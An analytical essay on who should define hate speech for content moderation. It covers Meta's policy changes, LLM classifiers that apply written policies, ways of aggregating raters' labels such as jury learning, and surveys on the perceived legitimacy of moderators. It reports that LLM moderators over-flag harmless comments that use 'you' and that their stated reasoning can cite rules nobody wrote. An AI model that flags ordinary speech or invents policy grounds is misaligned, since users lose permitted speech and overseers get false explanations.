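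Ynetnews reports that the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, after Meta began recommending more political content. The last two columns of the table take this into account.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
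| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Hateful comments more than quadrupled, but their share of all comments rose about 1.7-fold, and the share that were bullying did not change. The raw count better measures what the politicians faced, since extra polite comments don't offset the additional abuse, but the share is better evidence of whether moderation became weaker. It suggests that hate and threats did increase, though by much less than the headline figure. Politics may also have become angrier in those months for reasons unrelated to Meta.

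Because CCDH used Meta's current rules for both periods, a comment calling a gay congressman mentally ill, which those rules allow, should not have counted in either. The study therefore provides little evidence about the harm caused by the new permissions. It mainly concerns enforcement of the remaining rules, and Meta had cut back that enforcement at the same time. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million in six months, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

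In manual checks, the models' labels were about 79% accurate. This probably means that the checkers agreed with about 79% of the flags, in which case roughly 6,300 of the 30,000 comments flagged as hateful were false alarms. If the models had instead labelled 79% of all the comments correctly, they would have missed well over a million abusive ones, because they flagged only about 100,000 in total. The increase would still hold if the rate of false alarms was the same in both periods. Many of CCDH's example comments disappeared from Facebook hours before publication, which suggests that Meta, or the people who wrote them, also thought they broke the rules.

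Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to content breaking Meta's rules, so it can stay level across Facebook while abuse of politicians rises. Almost all of 2025 came after Meta rewrote its rules, so the 2025 figure can't be used to compare the old rules with the new ones. Comments that Meta had decided to allow also no longer counted towards the prevalence of hateful conduct.

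In an earlier dispute, Meta and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, likewise each applied their own definition of harm. The ADL used its own antisemitism classifier on 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, and blamed Meta's new policy for a rise in hate. According to JNS, Meta answered that the old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples in the ADL's report. If so, those examples are poor evidence about the change in policy, but they may still be antisemitic.

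Outsiders could check such claims more easily if platforms released more data. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on moderation, but that all three are contesting the requests.

### When a model reads the policy

A developer who disagrees with how raters labeled an ordinary classifier's training data has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. Some newer language models instead take a written policy as input along with each post and label the post according to that policy. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download.

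Suppose a policy bans claims that a group is mentally ill. A model that applies the written policy should flag "Gay people are mentally ill". If someone adds Meta's exception for gender and sexual orientation, the same model should immediately allow the post, without retraining or new labels. Raters who disagreed with the exception would have no chance to object.

Whoever writes the policy also chooses its examples, which can matter as much as the definition. A ban on slurs "except in friendly use" leaves it unclear whether a drag performer's joke is allowed, but an example that allows a similar joke nearly settles the question. Raters used to decide many such cases one by one. If the policy's author also supplies the reference labels used to test the model, a high score means only that the model applies the policy as its author would.

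These models don't follow policies perfectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to match the reference label under every one. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 52.2% for a model that OpenAI uses internally. The test is demanding, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

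Raters still have some influence. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines, because that model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. A post that these classifiers don't flag may never be checked against the written policy. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard produces can also include invented rules, so a platform that showed it to users might give them a reason that its policy team never wrote.

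Models also have their own biases. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions that human raters had used for 1.25 million news comments. By majority vote, the raters labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or similar words at least four times. A single human rater, compared with the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% respectively.

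Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". This comment plainly isn't a personal attack, though some comments full of "you" are attacks that the raters may have overlooked. All seven language models in the study tended to flag comments for using "you", even after Yue adjusted them to flag only as many comments as the raters did. People use "you" more often when they reply to each other, so a platform that relied on such a model would wrongly flag more of its users' conversations, even though nobody had written a rule against them.

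Overall agreement with human raters didn't reveal the problem. At that adjusted rate, the two Claude models agreed with the raters best but gave the most distorted picture of how toxicity changes deeper in a thread. By their labels, it rose with each level of reply, while by the raters' labels it fell slightly. A policy team that checks only its model's average accuracy could easily miss this. The finding also bears on CCDH's count because comments on a politician's page often address the politician as "you", although Yue did not test the GPT models that CCDH used.

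The choice of model can also affect how a platform treats reclaimed slurs. When researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication compared older systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated sentences with slurs as harmful even when the sentences were positive, while some other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A policy team that wants to allow reclaimed slurs therefore has to check that its model allows them.

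In March 2026 Meta announced plans to use advanced AI models for content moderation. The Oversight Board welcomed likely benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of human moderators to disturbing material. It also warned about bias, invented output, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission to the Board from a nonprofit that fights antisemitism, gives the example of a juice box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy team could quickly add the emoji to its written policy, but someone who knows the code has to tell the team about it first.

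In October 2026 the Oversight Board began work on industry-wide guidance, drawing on confidential early access to Meta's new system. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) requests public comments on how to design and audit such systems, when to pass a case to a human, how to prevent bias, and how to explain decisions and handle appeals. The list of topics does not include who should write the policy that the models apply.

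## How can the judgements of several groups be combined?

A platform can ask several groups and combine their answers instead of leaving the decision to one group, such as its policy team. It needs an aggregation rule to do this, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite reference labels from the same answers.

### Twelve raters, three posts

Suppose twelve raters judge three posts about a minority group. Three belong to the group and nine do not. Post A politely hints that members of the group are criminals. All three ingroup raters and two of the nine others call it harmful. Post B is a friendly joke in which a member of the group uses a reclaimed slur. None of the ingroup raters calls it harmful, but seven of the others do. Post C criticises a custom common in the group. Two ingroup raters call it harmful and none of the others does.

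A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. Five of the twelve raters object to post A (42%), so it gets no harm label, while seven object to post B (58%), so it does. Another rule gives the two groups equal weight by averaging their percentages. The average for post A is 61% (from 100% and 22%) and for post B is 39% (from 0% and 78%), so post A now gets the harm label and post B does not. The table also includes a rule that counts only ingroup raters, and one that lets either group flag a post if most of its raters object.

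| Rule | Post A (polite insinuation) | Post B (reclaimed slur) | Post C (criticism of a custom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all twelve | 42%, no label | 58%, harmful | 17%, no label |
| Equal weight for each group | 61%, harmful | 39%, no label | 33%, no label |
| Ingroup raters only | 100%, harmful | 0%, no label | 67%, harmful |
| Any group can flag | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

If the ingroup raters are right about posts A and B, majority vote misses one harm and amplifies another. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help, because the ingroup would still have a quarter of the votes.

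Equal weight avoids both mistakes, but it makes each ingroup rater count three times as much as an outgroup rater. If one of the three ingroup raters had judged post A acceptable, its score would have fallen from 61% to 44% and it would have lost its label. With these weights, twelve raters give an estimate about as precise as nine equally weighted ones. A unanimous ingroup also needs only one outsider's support to get a post labelled, which may be more power than people who propose "equal weight" intend.

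Counting only ingroup raters makes the label depend entirely on three people. Members of a community often disagree, so another three might have judged differently. It also lets two of the three raters restrict criticism that no outsider found harmful.

The any-group rule rarely misses a harm that most members of some group recognise, but it also labels the joke and the criticism as harmful. Such mistakes become more common as more groups are added. If each of ten groups wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the rule would label about 40% of harmless posts as harmful. Groups do seem to object to different things. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups judged as unsafe some items that the majority had labelled safe.

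A flag for any group is also different from a flag for any rater. Chen and Lee simulated panels of five moderators in which a single objection was enough to remove a comment. When LGB people made up 10% of the pool of moderators, LGB users' protection was 13.8 percentage points lower than other users'. When 90% were, it was 18.6 points higher. Under a majority rule the gaps were much smaller, at 5.9 points lower and 2.9 points higher. Letting anyone object sounds like a safeguard for minorities, but most objections come from whoever holds most of the seats. (The rule also removes far more comments, which by itself would widen the gaps.)

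### Soft labels and reliable raters

A developer could instead keep the percentages, which researchers call soft labels, rather than reduce each one to a single verdict, or hard label. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But soft labels of 0.42 for post A and 0.58 for post B don't show that the ingroup was unanimous about both. A moderator also needs a threshold to act on them, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as a majority vote.

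Another common fix is to give more weight to reliable raters. This is a form of what *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* calls epistemic voting, which assumes that a correct answer exists and uses the voting rule most likely to find it. With harm labels, this can backfire. If a developer measures reliability by agreement with the majority, the developer will count all three ingroup raters as wrong about posts A and B and give their ratings less weight on the next post.

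*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested other methods on HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters had sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. Training a classifier on soft labels brought no significant improvement on disputed posts. Predicting each rater's label separately and then averaging the predictions didn't bring the results closer to the minority's view either. About 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label. Three people labelled each post, so a program that copied one of them at random would match a two-to-one majority 67% of the time. The minority's view therefore isn't losing much more often than it would under random copying. Making it prevail more often would require giving it extra weight.

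### How jury learning works

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers should choose those weights openly. Their system lets a developer choose who sits on an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would rate a comment none of them has seen.

The system first models every rater in a data set. Gordon and colleagues used the 0-to-4 toxicity ratings that Chen and Lee later analysed, usually about 20 from each person. They borrowed a method from film recommendation services, which use a viewer's past ratings and those of similar viewers to predict whether that viewer will like a film. Each prediction combines the text of the comment, the groups the rater belongs to, and a component specific to that rater.

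The developer then assigns the seats, normally twelve. Half might go to women, for example, with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black jurors. A seat can also be reserved for a narrower group, such as Black LGBTQ+ women. If the data has too few raters from a group, the system rejects that group and prompts the developer to collect more.

To reach a verdict, the program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. Another draw might give a different answer, so the program convenes 100 such juries and takes the median of their averages. Statisticians call this a median-of-means estimate. Suppose five juries had averages of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0, and a score of 1 or more counted as toxic. The mean of the five is 1.3, so one unusual jury would get the comment labelled toxic. The median is 0.9, so the comment would pass.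 The median reduces the effect of bad predictions about a few jurors, but it can't correct for a model that predicts a whole group's ratings wrongly.

The jury's makeup can change depending on whom a post targets. For example, six of the twelve seats might stay fixed, while the other six go to women when a tweet mentions #MeToo and to Black jurors when it mentions Black Lives Matter. Gordon and colleagues also describe a news-sharing site that reserves four seats for members of the group an article is about.

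Another function finds the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict, which can be as small as one seat. Suppose jurors object to posts A and B in the same proportions as the raters in the example. On a jury with four ingroup members out of twelve, the expected share of jurors objecting would be 48% for post A and 52% for post B, so only post B, the joke, would get a harm label. With five ingroup members, the shares would be 55% and 45%, and both labels would change. The content of the posts doesn't determine whether four or five is the right number.

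### The test with moderators

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat service Discord, to read sample comments and then design a jury for an imaginary platform. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. About a quarter of the jurors were White, compared with about three-quarters of the people who had originally rated the comments. The proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high among the jurors as among the original raters. Thirteen of the moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

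On average, the juries classified 13.6% of comments differently from a standard classifier. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) takes this result to show that "truth" is a product of who is "invited to the table". The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the juries and the standard classifier differed in their software as well as in whose views they represented. Some classifications might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters, but the experiment didn't include one. It also can't show that the new labels were better, because nobody asked the communities concerned to check them.

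Across all raters, the system's predictions differed from people's real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. For the jurors selected by the moderators' specifications, the errors were 0.62 and 1.05. The standard classifier makes the same prediction for everyone, so it was bound to do badly on people with unusual views.

A version of the system that was given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which is consistent with what Orlikowski and colleagues found. Drawing 100 juries partly evens out the differences between individuals, but it hides disagreements within the group unless the developer looks at the individual votes.

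### Predicting the targeted group's view

A developer may misread whom a comment targets, or pick jurors likely to confirm the developer's own opinion. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore used a model to identify the group or groups a comment could harm. A second model predicts how raters from those groups would score the comment, based on their demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online. A platform can then look for comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority.

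Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the ratings that Gordon and colleagues had used. Their system's error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. The system also predicted more accurately how much members of the group would disagree. This is useful because a comment that divides the targeted group may need human review.

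Identifying the target was harder. In a check of 100 comments, the model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. About one comment in five would therefore have gone to the wrong jury. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that comments that set groups against each other are especially difficult. For example, the comment "Muslim immigrants have made this street unsafe for gay people" insults Muslims, but gay people on the street may regard it as a warning, so juries drawn from the two groups might reach different verdicts.

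The improvement in predicting ratings may also come partly from identifying individual raters, since fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one rater. But just three details about each rater (race, social media use and whether they considered toxic posts a problem) predicted ratings about as accurately as the full set of demographics. The rater's opinion about toxic posts was as informative by itself as race.

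Perhaps developers should assign seats by outlook. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters by how often they agreed with each other, regardless of identity, and predicted labels better than a majority vote or a separate model for each rater. This method can find divisions inside a community that a demographic form would miss. However, a developer who gives seven of twelve seats to people who flag a lot of content has largely decided the outcome. Seats for the targeted group can at least be justified without considering how its members will vote.

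A developer could also use specially chosen juries only for disputed posts, and not for clear cases such as plain threats. Knowing raters' demographics improves predictions mainly on disputed posts and, according to *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, can make them worse on clear ones.

### Simulated dissenters

Minority jurors can change a verdict only if the software predicts their disagreement accurately. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual raters' labels on 46 data sets. The methods were less accurate for people who often disagreed with other raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average squared error was about 0.4 higher for each standard deviation increase in a rater's tendency to disagree. People who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting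 more labels from dissenters may not solve the problem.

Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test the model behind jury learning. Some of the raters who disagreed with everyone may also have been careless, and no method can predict careless answers. But Chen and Lee found a similar weakness in a model they based on jury learning. It reproduced each group's overall removal rate to within about one percentage point. But on the most toxic comments, the gaps it predicted between groups were about half their real size until the researchers corrected them, and none of six alternative designs solved this. Adding Black jurors to such a model would capture some of their disagreement with White jurors, but probably too little.

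### Who picks the jury?

Jury learning still requires someone to decide whose judgement counts by choosing the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The system also makes manipulation easier, because a developer can try different juries and keep the one with the most convenient verdicts.

Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already has a jury. If nobody chooses one, the jury is whoever labelled the data, and in their data those people were mostly White. This is a good reason to make the choice openly, but it doesn't support any particular choice. Gordon and colleagues also want companies to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out others. People could then challenge a selection, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors for an impermissible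 reason such as race. But the company would rule on the challenge itself, where a court has a judge to do so, unless it had given that power to someone else.

Fixing the seats for a whole class of posts before seeing how any jury would vote is a better protection against shopping for verdicts. The platform's users could also choose the seats together, as they do in Gordon and colleagues' example of the news-sharing site. Somebody would still have to decide which users take part, but people can more easily agree on a fair way of choosing a jury when nobody knows which verdicts it will produce.

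With Fleisig and colleagues' system, a developer doesn't have to choose whose judgements count for each comment, but that choice is still built into the system. It follows the general principle that people whom a comment may harm are well placed to judge it. Software identifies the groups that a comment targets, so a group that it can't recognise gets no jury.

Companies may also use a jury to avoid blame. A platform could say that "the jury" removed a post, although the platform chose the jurors, wrote the software and decided which posts to send them. Gordon and colleagues recognise this danger and hold that the organisation remains responsible.

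### Jurors who never agreed to serve

The simulated jurors are based on real people who agreed to rate some comments for money. The system then votes in their place on thousands of comments they have never read, perhaps for a platform they dislike. Its output can list each juror's number, gender, race, politics and predicted vote. If someone linked that record to a name, it could expose the person's private characteristics and attribute to them opinions they don't hold.

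Ordinary classifiers also extrapolate from people's labels without asking them, but they aren't designed to predict how a particular person, such as juror 1023, would vote. Developers could get proper consent by telling raters how they will use the models and letting them withdraw. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters that others might recover their private attributes, and using mathematical techniques that make this harder.

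Even with consent, the simulation would differ from a real jury, whose members can hear an argument and change their minds. Gordon and colleagues state that their system leaves out deliberation. If a rater comes to accept a slur as reclaimed, the model will still predict that the rater would object to it until somebody collects new labels.

Developers can avoid modelling real people by asking a language model to play a character. *SPAR-Hate* (2026) includes a "Victim Persona", whose instructions describe it as "highly sensitive" and tell it to put itself in the shoes of the attacked group. This removes the problem of consent, but the writer of the instructions decides how sensitive a victim is. With a model of a real rater, researchers can at least measure how far its judgements differ from that rater's.

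The most convincing reply is to use predictions only to decide when to ask real people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend something similar. They say their model should help developers find comments that need more labels from a particular community, and should not replace those labels. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a similar system, *Venire*, for volunteer moderators on Reddit. It predicts how each moderator would judge a post and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree. The moderators then cast the votes themselves.

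In a simulation with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a smaller set of labels based on a real Reddit rule, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. With three-member panels, each case would need an average of about 1.7 judgements in the first simulation and 2.2 in the second, compared with three if every case went to a panel. But Venire looks only for disagreement within the existing team. If nobody on the team belongs to the group that post A insults, they may all pass it, and Venire would not send it to a panel.

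### Separate standards for separate communities

Weighting votes assumes that everyone needs the same label. Reddit and Discord instead let volunteer moderators set many of the rules for their own communities. A forum for gay men could allow the joke in post B while a forum for schoolteachers removes it, and neither would have to outvote the other. Individual users could also choose their own filters.

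This works well when the harm comes mainly from reading the post, but not for post A. If post A appeared only in a forum where everyone enjoyed it, members of the insulted group might never see it, but readers there could still come to believe that their neighbours from that group are criminals. A filter has the same weakness, since it hides a smear from its target while everyone else can still see it. The platform therefore needs a minimum standard for all communities, which again raises the question of who should write it.

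Posts can also move from one community to another. If someone copies the joke from the gay men's forum into a general feed, the platform has to choose between the forum's standard and the general feed's. Readers in the general feed may not know that the author is gay, which is what made the joke acceptable on the forum.

Small communities do not always agree either. Koshy and colleagues cite research in which disputes about rules split communities into separate groups. Splitting can be reasonable for a hobby forum, but people who leave a town's only busy discussion group lose their audience, and they are likely to be the minority.

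### Dividing the work

A platform could also give each group a different job. The targeted community might write the definition of harmful content because it knows the harm, and trained raters might apply that definition because they are skilled at applying rules. A representative sample of the public might set the threshold for removal, since everyone has a claim to an equal say in how much speech to restrict.

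For a post like A, this has an advantage over weighted votes. Giving ingroup raters extra weight cancels out the mistakes of the seven outsiders who missed the insinuation, but those outsiders are still as likely to miss the next one. A guideline in which members explain the insinuation might help them recognise it. In the Microsoft disability study, which came close to this arrangement, advocacy organisations refined the definitions and experts labelled the images.

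Applying a rule still requires judgement. Reddit moderators usually write their rules together but enforce them individually. Koshy and colleagues cite two audits in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. In 26% to 28% of cases, moderators' answers differed from what had actually happened to the comment. If the people who apply a community's definition read it this differently, they are partly rewriting it, so the community would need to review a sample of their decisions and correct the guideline.

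Whoever sets the threshold for removing posts can also undo the community's definition of harmful content without changing its wording. Suppose 1,000 posts meet that definition, and a classifier scores 900 of them above 0.5 but only 200 above 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would leave 100 of the posts up, while a threshold of 0.9 would leave up 800. The effect would be easier to see if the people setting the threshold had to state how many harmful posts they were willing to miss and how many harmless ones they were willing to remove.

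Some disagreements can't be settled within one group's job. Suppose the community's definition covers both the insinuation in post A and the criticism in post C, and the classifier scores both at 0.95. If the public wants to remove the insinuation and keep the criticism, no threshold can separate them. The public would need a say in the definition, which was supposed to be the community's job.

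## Whose decisions do users accept as legitimate?

Some users will dislike any decision about a divisive post, no matter who makes it, but the platform needs them to accept it. Two experiments have measured how much Americans' acceptance depends on who decides.

### Four bodies, the same posts

Pan and colleagues recruited American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk and kept 93 responses after discarding those that failed attention checks. Each participant saw four decisions to leave up or take down real Facebook posts. The researchers randomly chose each decision and whether to attribute it to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants learned only at the end that none of these bodies had made the decisions.

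The experiment used nine posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. The researchers chose them from 58 candidates, looking for posts that had sharply divided a separate group of users.

After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with how the body had handled the decision, that the body could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should be the authority making such decisions. The five ratings add up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

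Pan and colleagues expected the jury to do best, because juries are democratic and independent of the company, but the expert panel scored 1.7 points above the jury and 1.8 above the algorithm. It also scored 1.0 point above the contractor, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study had so few participants that only differences of about 1.5 points or more would have been. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) nevertheless lists contractors among the bodies that experts beat.

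Participants' comments help explain the jury's poor result. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them properly. One objected that jurors "could be just about anybody". Half of the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but many doubted that it could understand language well enough to be trusted.

Users' agreement with the outcome affected perceived legitimacy more than any of these factors. Each step up a five-point scale of agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 1.9 points, and moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised it by about 7.4. A platform that replaced an algorithm with an expert panel would therefore lose the whole gain in legitimacy if users agreed with the panel's decisions one step less than with the algorithm's.

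Part of this effect is true almost by definition, since one of the five statements was about satisfaction with the decision. But Pan and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they analysed the statements separately, so people seem to trust a body less after a single decision they dislike. Disagreement also lowered each body's score by about the same number of points. If expert panels made unwelcome decisions easier to accept, their score should have fallen less, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 93.

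Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft a platform's guidelines, but their experiment can't support this recommendation because it covered only decisions about individual posts.

### Nine kinds of decision-maker

People may mostly approve of whoever agrees with them, so a harder test is how they rate a body that has ruled against them. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 3,000 Americans, matched to the national population by quotas. Each participant rated 20 imaginary juries that decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading", and was told to suppose that they disagreed with the jury's decision.

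Participants rated five statements much like those in the earlier experiment, this time from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers. A score of 4 is neutral. The table gives the score for the simplest version of each decision-maker. The juries shown have three members who don't discuss the content, and the lay jurors have no special qualifications.

| Who decides | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
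| Experts on the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Americans apparently considered decisions by the head of a social media company no more legitimate than a coin flip. The question gave Mark Zuckerberg as an example, so the answers may partly reflect opinions of him. People might see a policy team with published rules as more legitimate, but neither experiment included one.

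The perceived legitimacy of lay juries rose significantly when they grew from 3 to 30 people, but expanding them to 3,000 did not raise it further. This is convenient for platforms, since 30 people are far easier to convene. But perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to how large a jury should be, because a random jury of 30 measures public opinion much less precisely. If the public is evenly split on a post, its margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a jury of 3,000.

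Scores also rose when jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Discussion raised scores for most juries, including by 0.16 points for subject experts. It made practically no difference for a politically balanced jury of three, perhaps because participants imagined an argument that nobody would win.

These gains largely added up when combined. A representative jury of 30 people who had passed the test and could discuss the content scored 4.21, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15. Neither score differed significantly from that of subject experts who worked separately. Experts who talked to each other were rated slightly higher, at about 4.33. But when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries about as often as these experts (67% or 68% of the time, versus 66%).

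The comparison is a little unfair to experts, because every expert jury had three members. A panel of 30 might have scored higher too, though 30 scholars of hate speech would be much harder to find than 30 members of the public.

Republicans and Democrats gave lay juries similar scores, but Republicans rated expert juries lower than Democrats did. Republicans still rated expert juries above a basic lay jury, but they preferred the best lay juries to the best expert ones. Democrats preferred the best expert juries, and independents rated the two about equally.

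Republicans, like Democrats, generally considered lay jurors more legitimate if they had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues therefore suspect that Republicans object to who the experts are, particularly their supposed political bias, rather than to expertise itself. A platform could respond by choosing experts with more varied politics, although the experiment did not test such a panel.

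### From misleading posts to hateful ones

Martel and colleagues' results may not apply to hate speech. Whether a vaccine causes infertility is a factual question that a doctor is better placed than most people to answer, but whether a joke about immigrants is hateful depends partly on the definition, and some users would regard a scholar of racism as a party to the dispute. Participants also saw no actual posts, so they had to imagine both the content and their disagreement with the decision.

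Pan and colleagues included hate speech in only three of their nine posts and reported only combined results for all nine. Both experiments took place in the United States. The ranking could be different in a country where people trust officials more, or each other less.

The effect of agreement is a particular problem for hate speech, because users and professionals often disagree about it. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of 863 registered users of an American publisher's comment section with those of its professional moderators. The comments contained violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexually explicit material or private information about someone. Users would have published about two-thirds of them, and they disagreed with the professionals mostly in certain categories, especially hate speech.

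Barnoy did not measure legitimacy, and professional moderators are not necessarily experts on hate. But if expert panels are similarly strict, users could approve of experts in a survey and then resent their decisions. Munzert and colleagues found that deleting hateful posts is popular in general, but when users disagree about a particular post, no decision-maker can give everyone the outcome they want.

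### Would users accept a panel from the targeted community?

Neither experiment included a panel drawn from the people a post targets, and no later study appears to have tested one. In September 2026, Chen and Lee cited only these two experiments for their claim that representative processes can make moderation seem more legitimate. Martel and colleagues' results give that claim some support, since a representative jury of three scored 0.3 points above three of the platform's users. Pan and colleagues' results don't support it, because their user jury scored below the experts and no better than the algorithm. Most members of a representative jury would also be outsiders to any small community.

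Sasse and Grossklags (2023) asked what women, as members of the targeted group, think of different ways to moderate sexist posts. Their experiment with 839 people varied whether the sexist content and the replies opposing it were visible, but not who made the moderation decision.

The closest evidence comes from politics. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) examines whether Americans care about the make-up of a committee that decides on women's issues. Participants read an invented news article about a committee of eight state legislators, either all male or half female, that was considering sexual harassment policy. Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate* reports that the study's two surveys covered more than 1,800 people in all, and that participants more readily accepted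 a decision against women's interests when women made up half of the committee.

By analogy, users might more readily accept a decision about an anti-gay joke if gay people helped to make it. But the women's presence lent legitimacy to a decision that went against women, so a platform could include a few community members to make an unpopular decision more acceptable without giving them any real influence over it.

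Users might also react differently to a panel made up entirely of community members than to one split evenly between members and outsiders. Outsiders could see the first as a group judging its own case, much as Pan and colleagues' participants worried about jurors who impose their own views. Research on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to consider a policy, gives this some support. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports that people tend to find an assembly more legitimate if they see its members as "people like me", and that unbalanced membership can reduce legitimacy, though not in every study. An all-Muslim panel may therefore gain acceptance among Muslims but lose it among other users.

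An average score would mostly reflect the reactions of people outside the targeted groups. Only 3% of Pan and colleagues' participants were Black, which is about three people, so we can learn almost nothing from their results about which moderators Black users would accept. Martel and colleagues had a much larger sample, but they compared participants by political party, not by whether they belonged to a group that hateful posts target.

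A proper test would show people moderation decisions on real posts about a group and randomly vary whether each decision is attributed to a panel of the group's members, a mixed panel, experts or a representative jury. Researchers would need to recruit enough members of the group to report their answers separately. They would also need to include decisions that members dislike, since people might approve of a community panel only because they expect it to agree with them.

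### Why acceptance is not a right to decide

Suppose a post mocks a group that makes up 5% of a platform's users. Every member of the group wants it removed, but 60% of the other users, or 57% of all users, want it to stay. If agreeing with a decision makes users see it as legitimate as strongly as Pan and colleagues found, a body that leaves the post up will probably get the higher average legitimacy score, even though it overruled the whole group. A platform that chose its decision-makers by these scores would tend to favour those who side with the majority.

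The scores also depend on what participants happened to know, because Pan and colleagues deliberately described each body in only a few words. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Participants who approved of the expert panel were approving of a brief description, which is much weaker than consenting to be governed by particular people. Estlund's objection that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority over others therefore still applies to experts whom most users trust.

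A low legitimacy score does not invalidate a good claim, such as a community's claim to a remedy after a platform wrongly removes its posts.

Companies can also make their decisions seem more legitimate by involving a body that has little power. Between 2012 and 2014 the Chinese platform Weibo assigned volunteers at random to committees that voted on reported posts, according to *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, studied eleven million of the platform's moderation cases from 2012 to 2021. They found that Weibo used its jurors' votes, which were usually one-sided, to endorse its own final decisions, so users who trusted the jury may have been trusting the company's judgment. The jurors' written reasons also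 suggested that their motivation was fading.

### Why a platform still needs acceptance

Whoever decides what counts as harmful needs both a good claim to do so and users' acceptance, because a platform relies on most users following its rules without being forced. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) cites work suggesting that people who see moderation as unjust may stop obeying the rules or punish offenders themselves. Users who do the punishing may well pick the wrong person or go too far.

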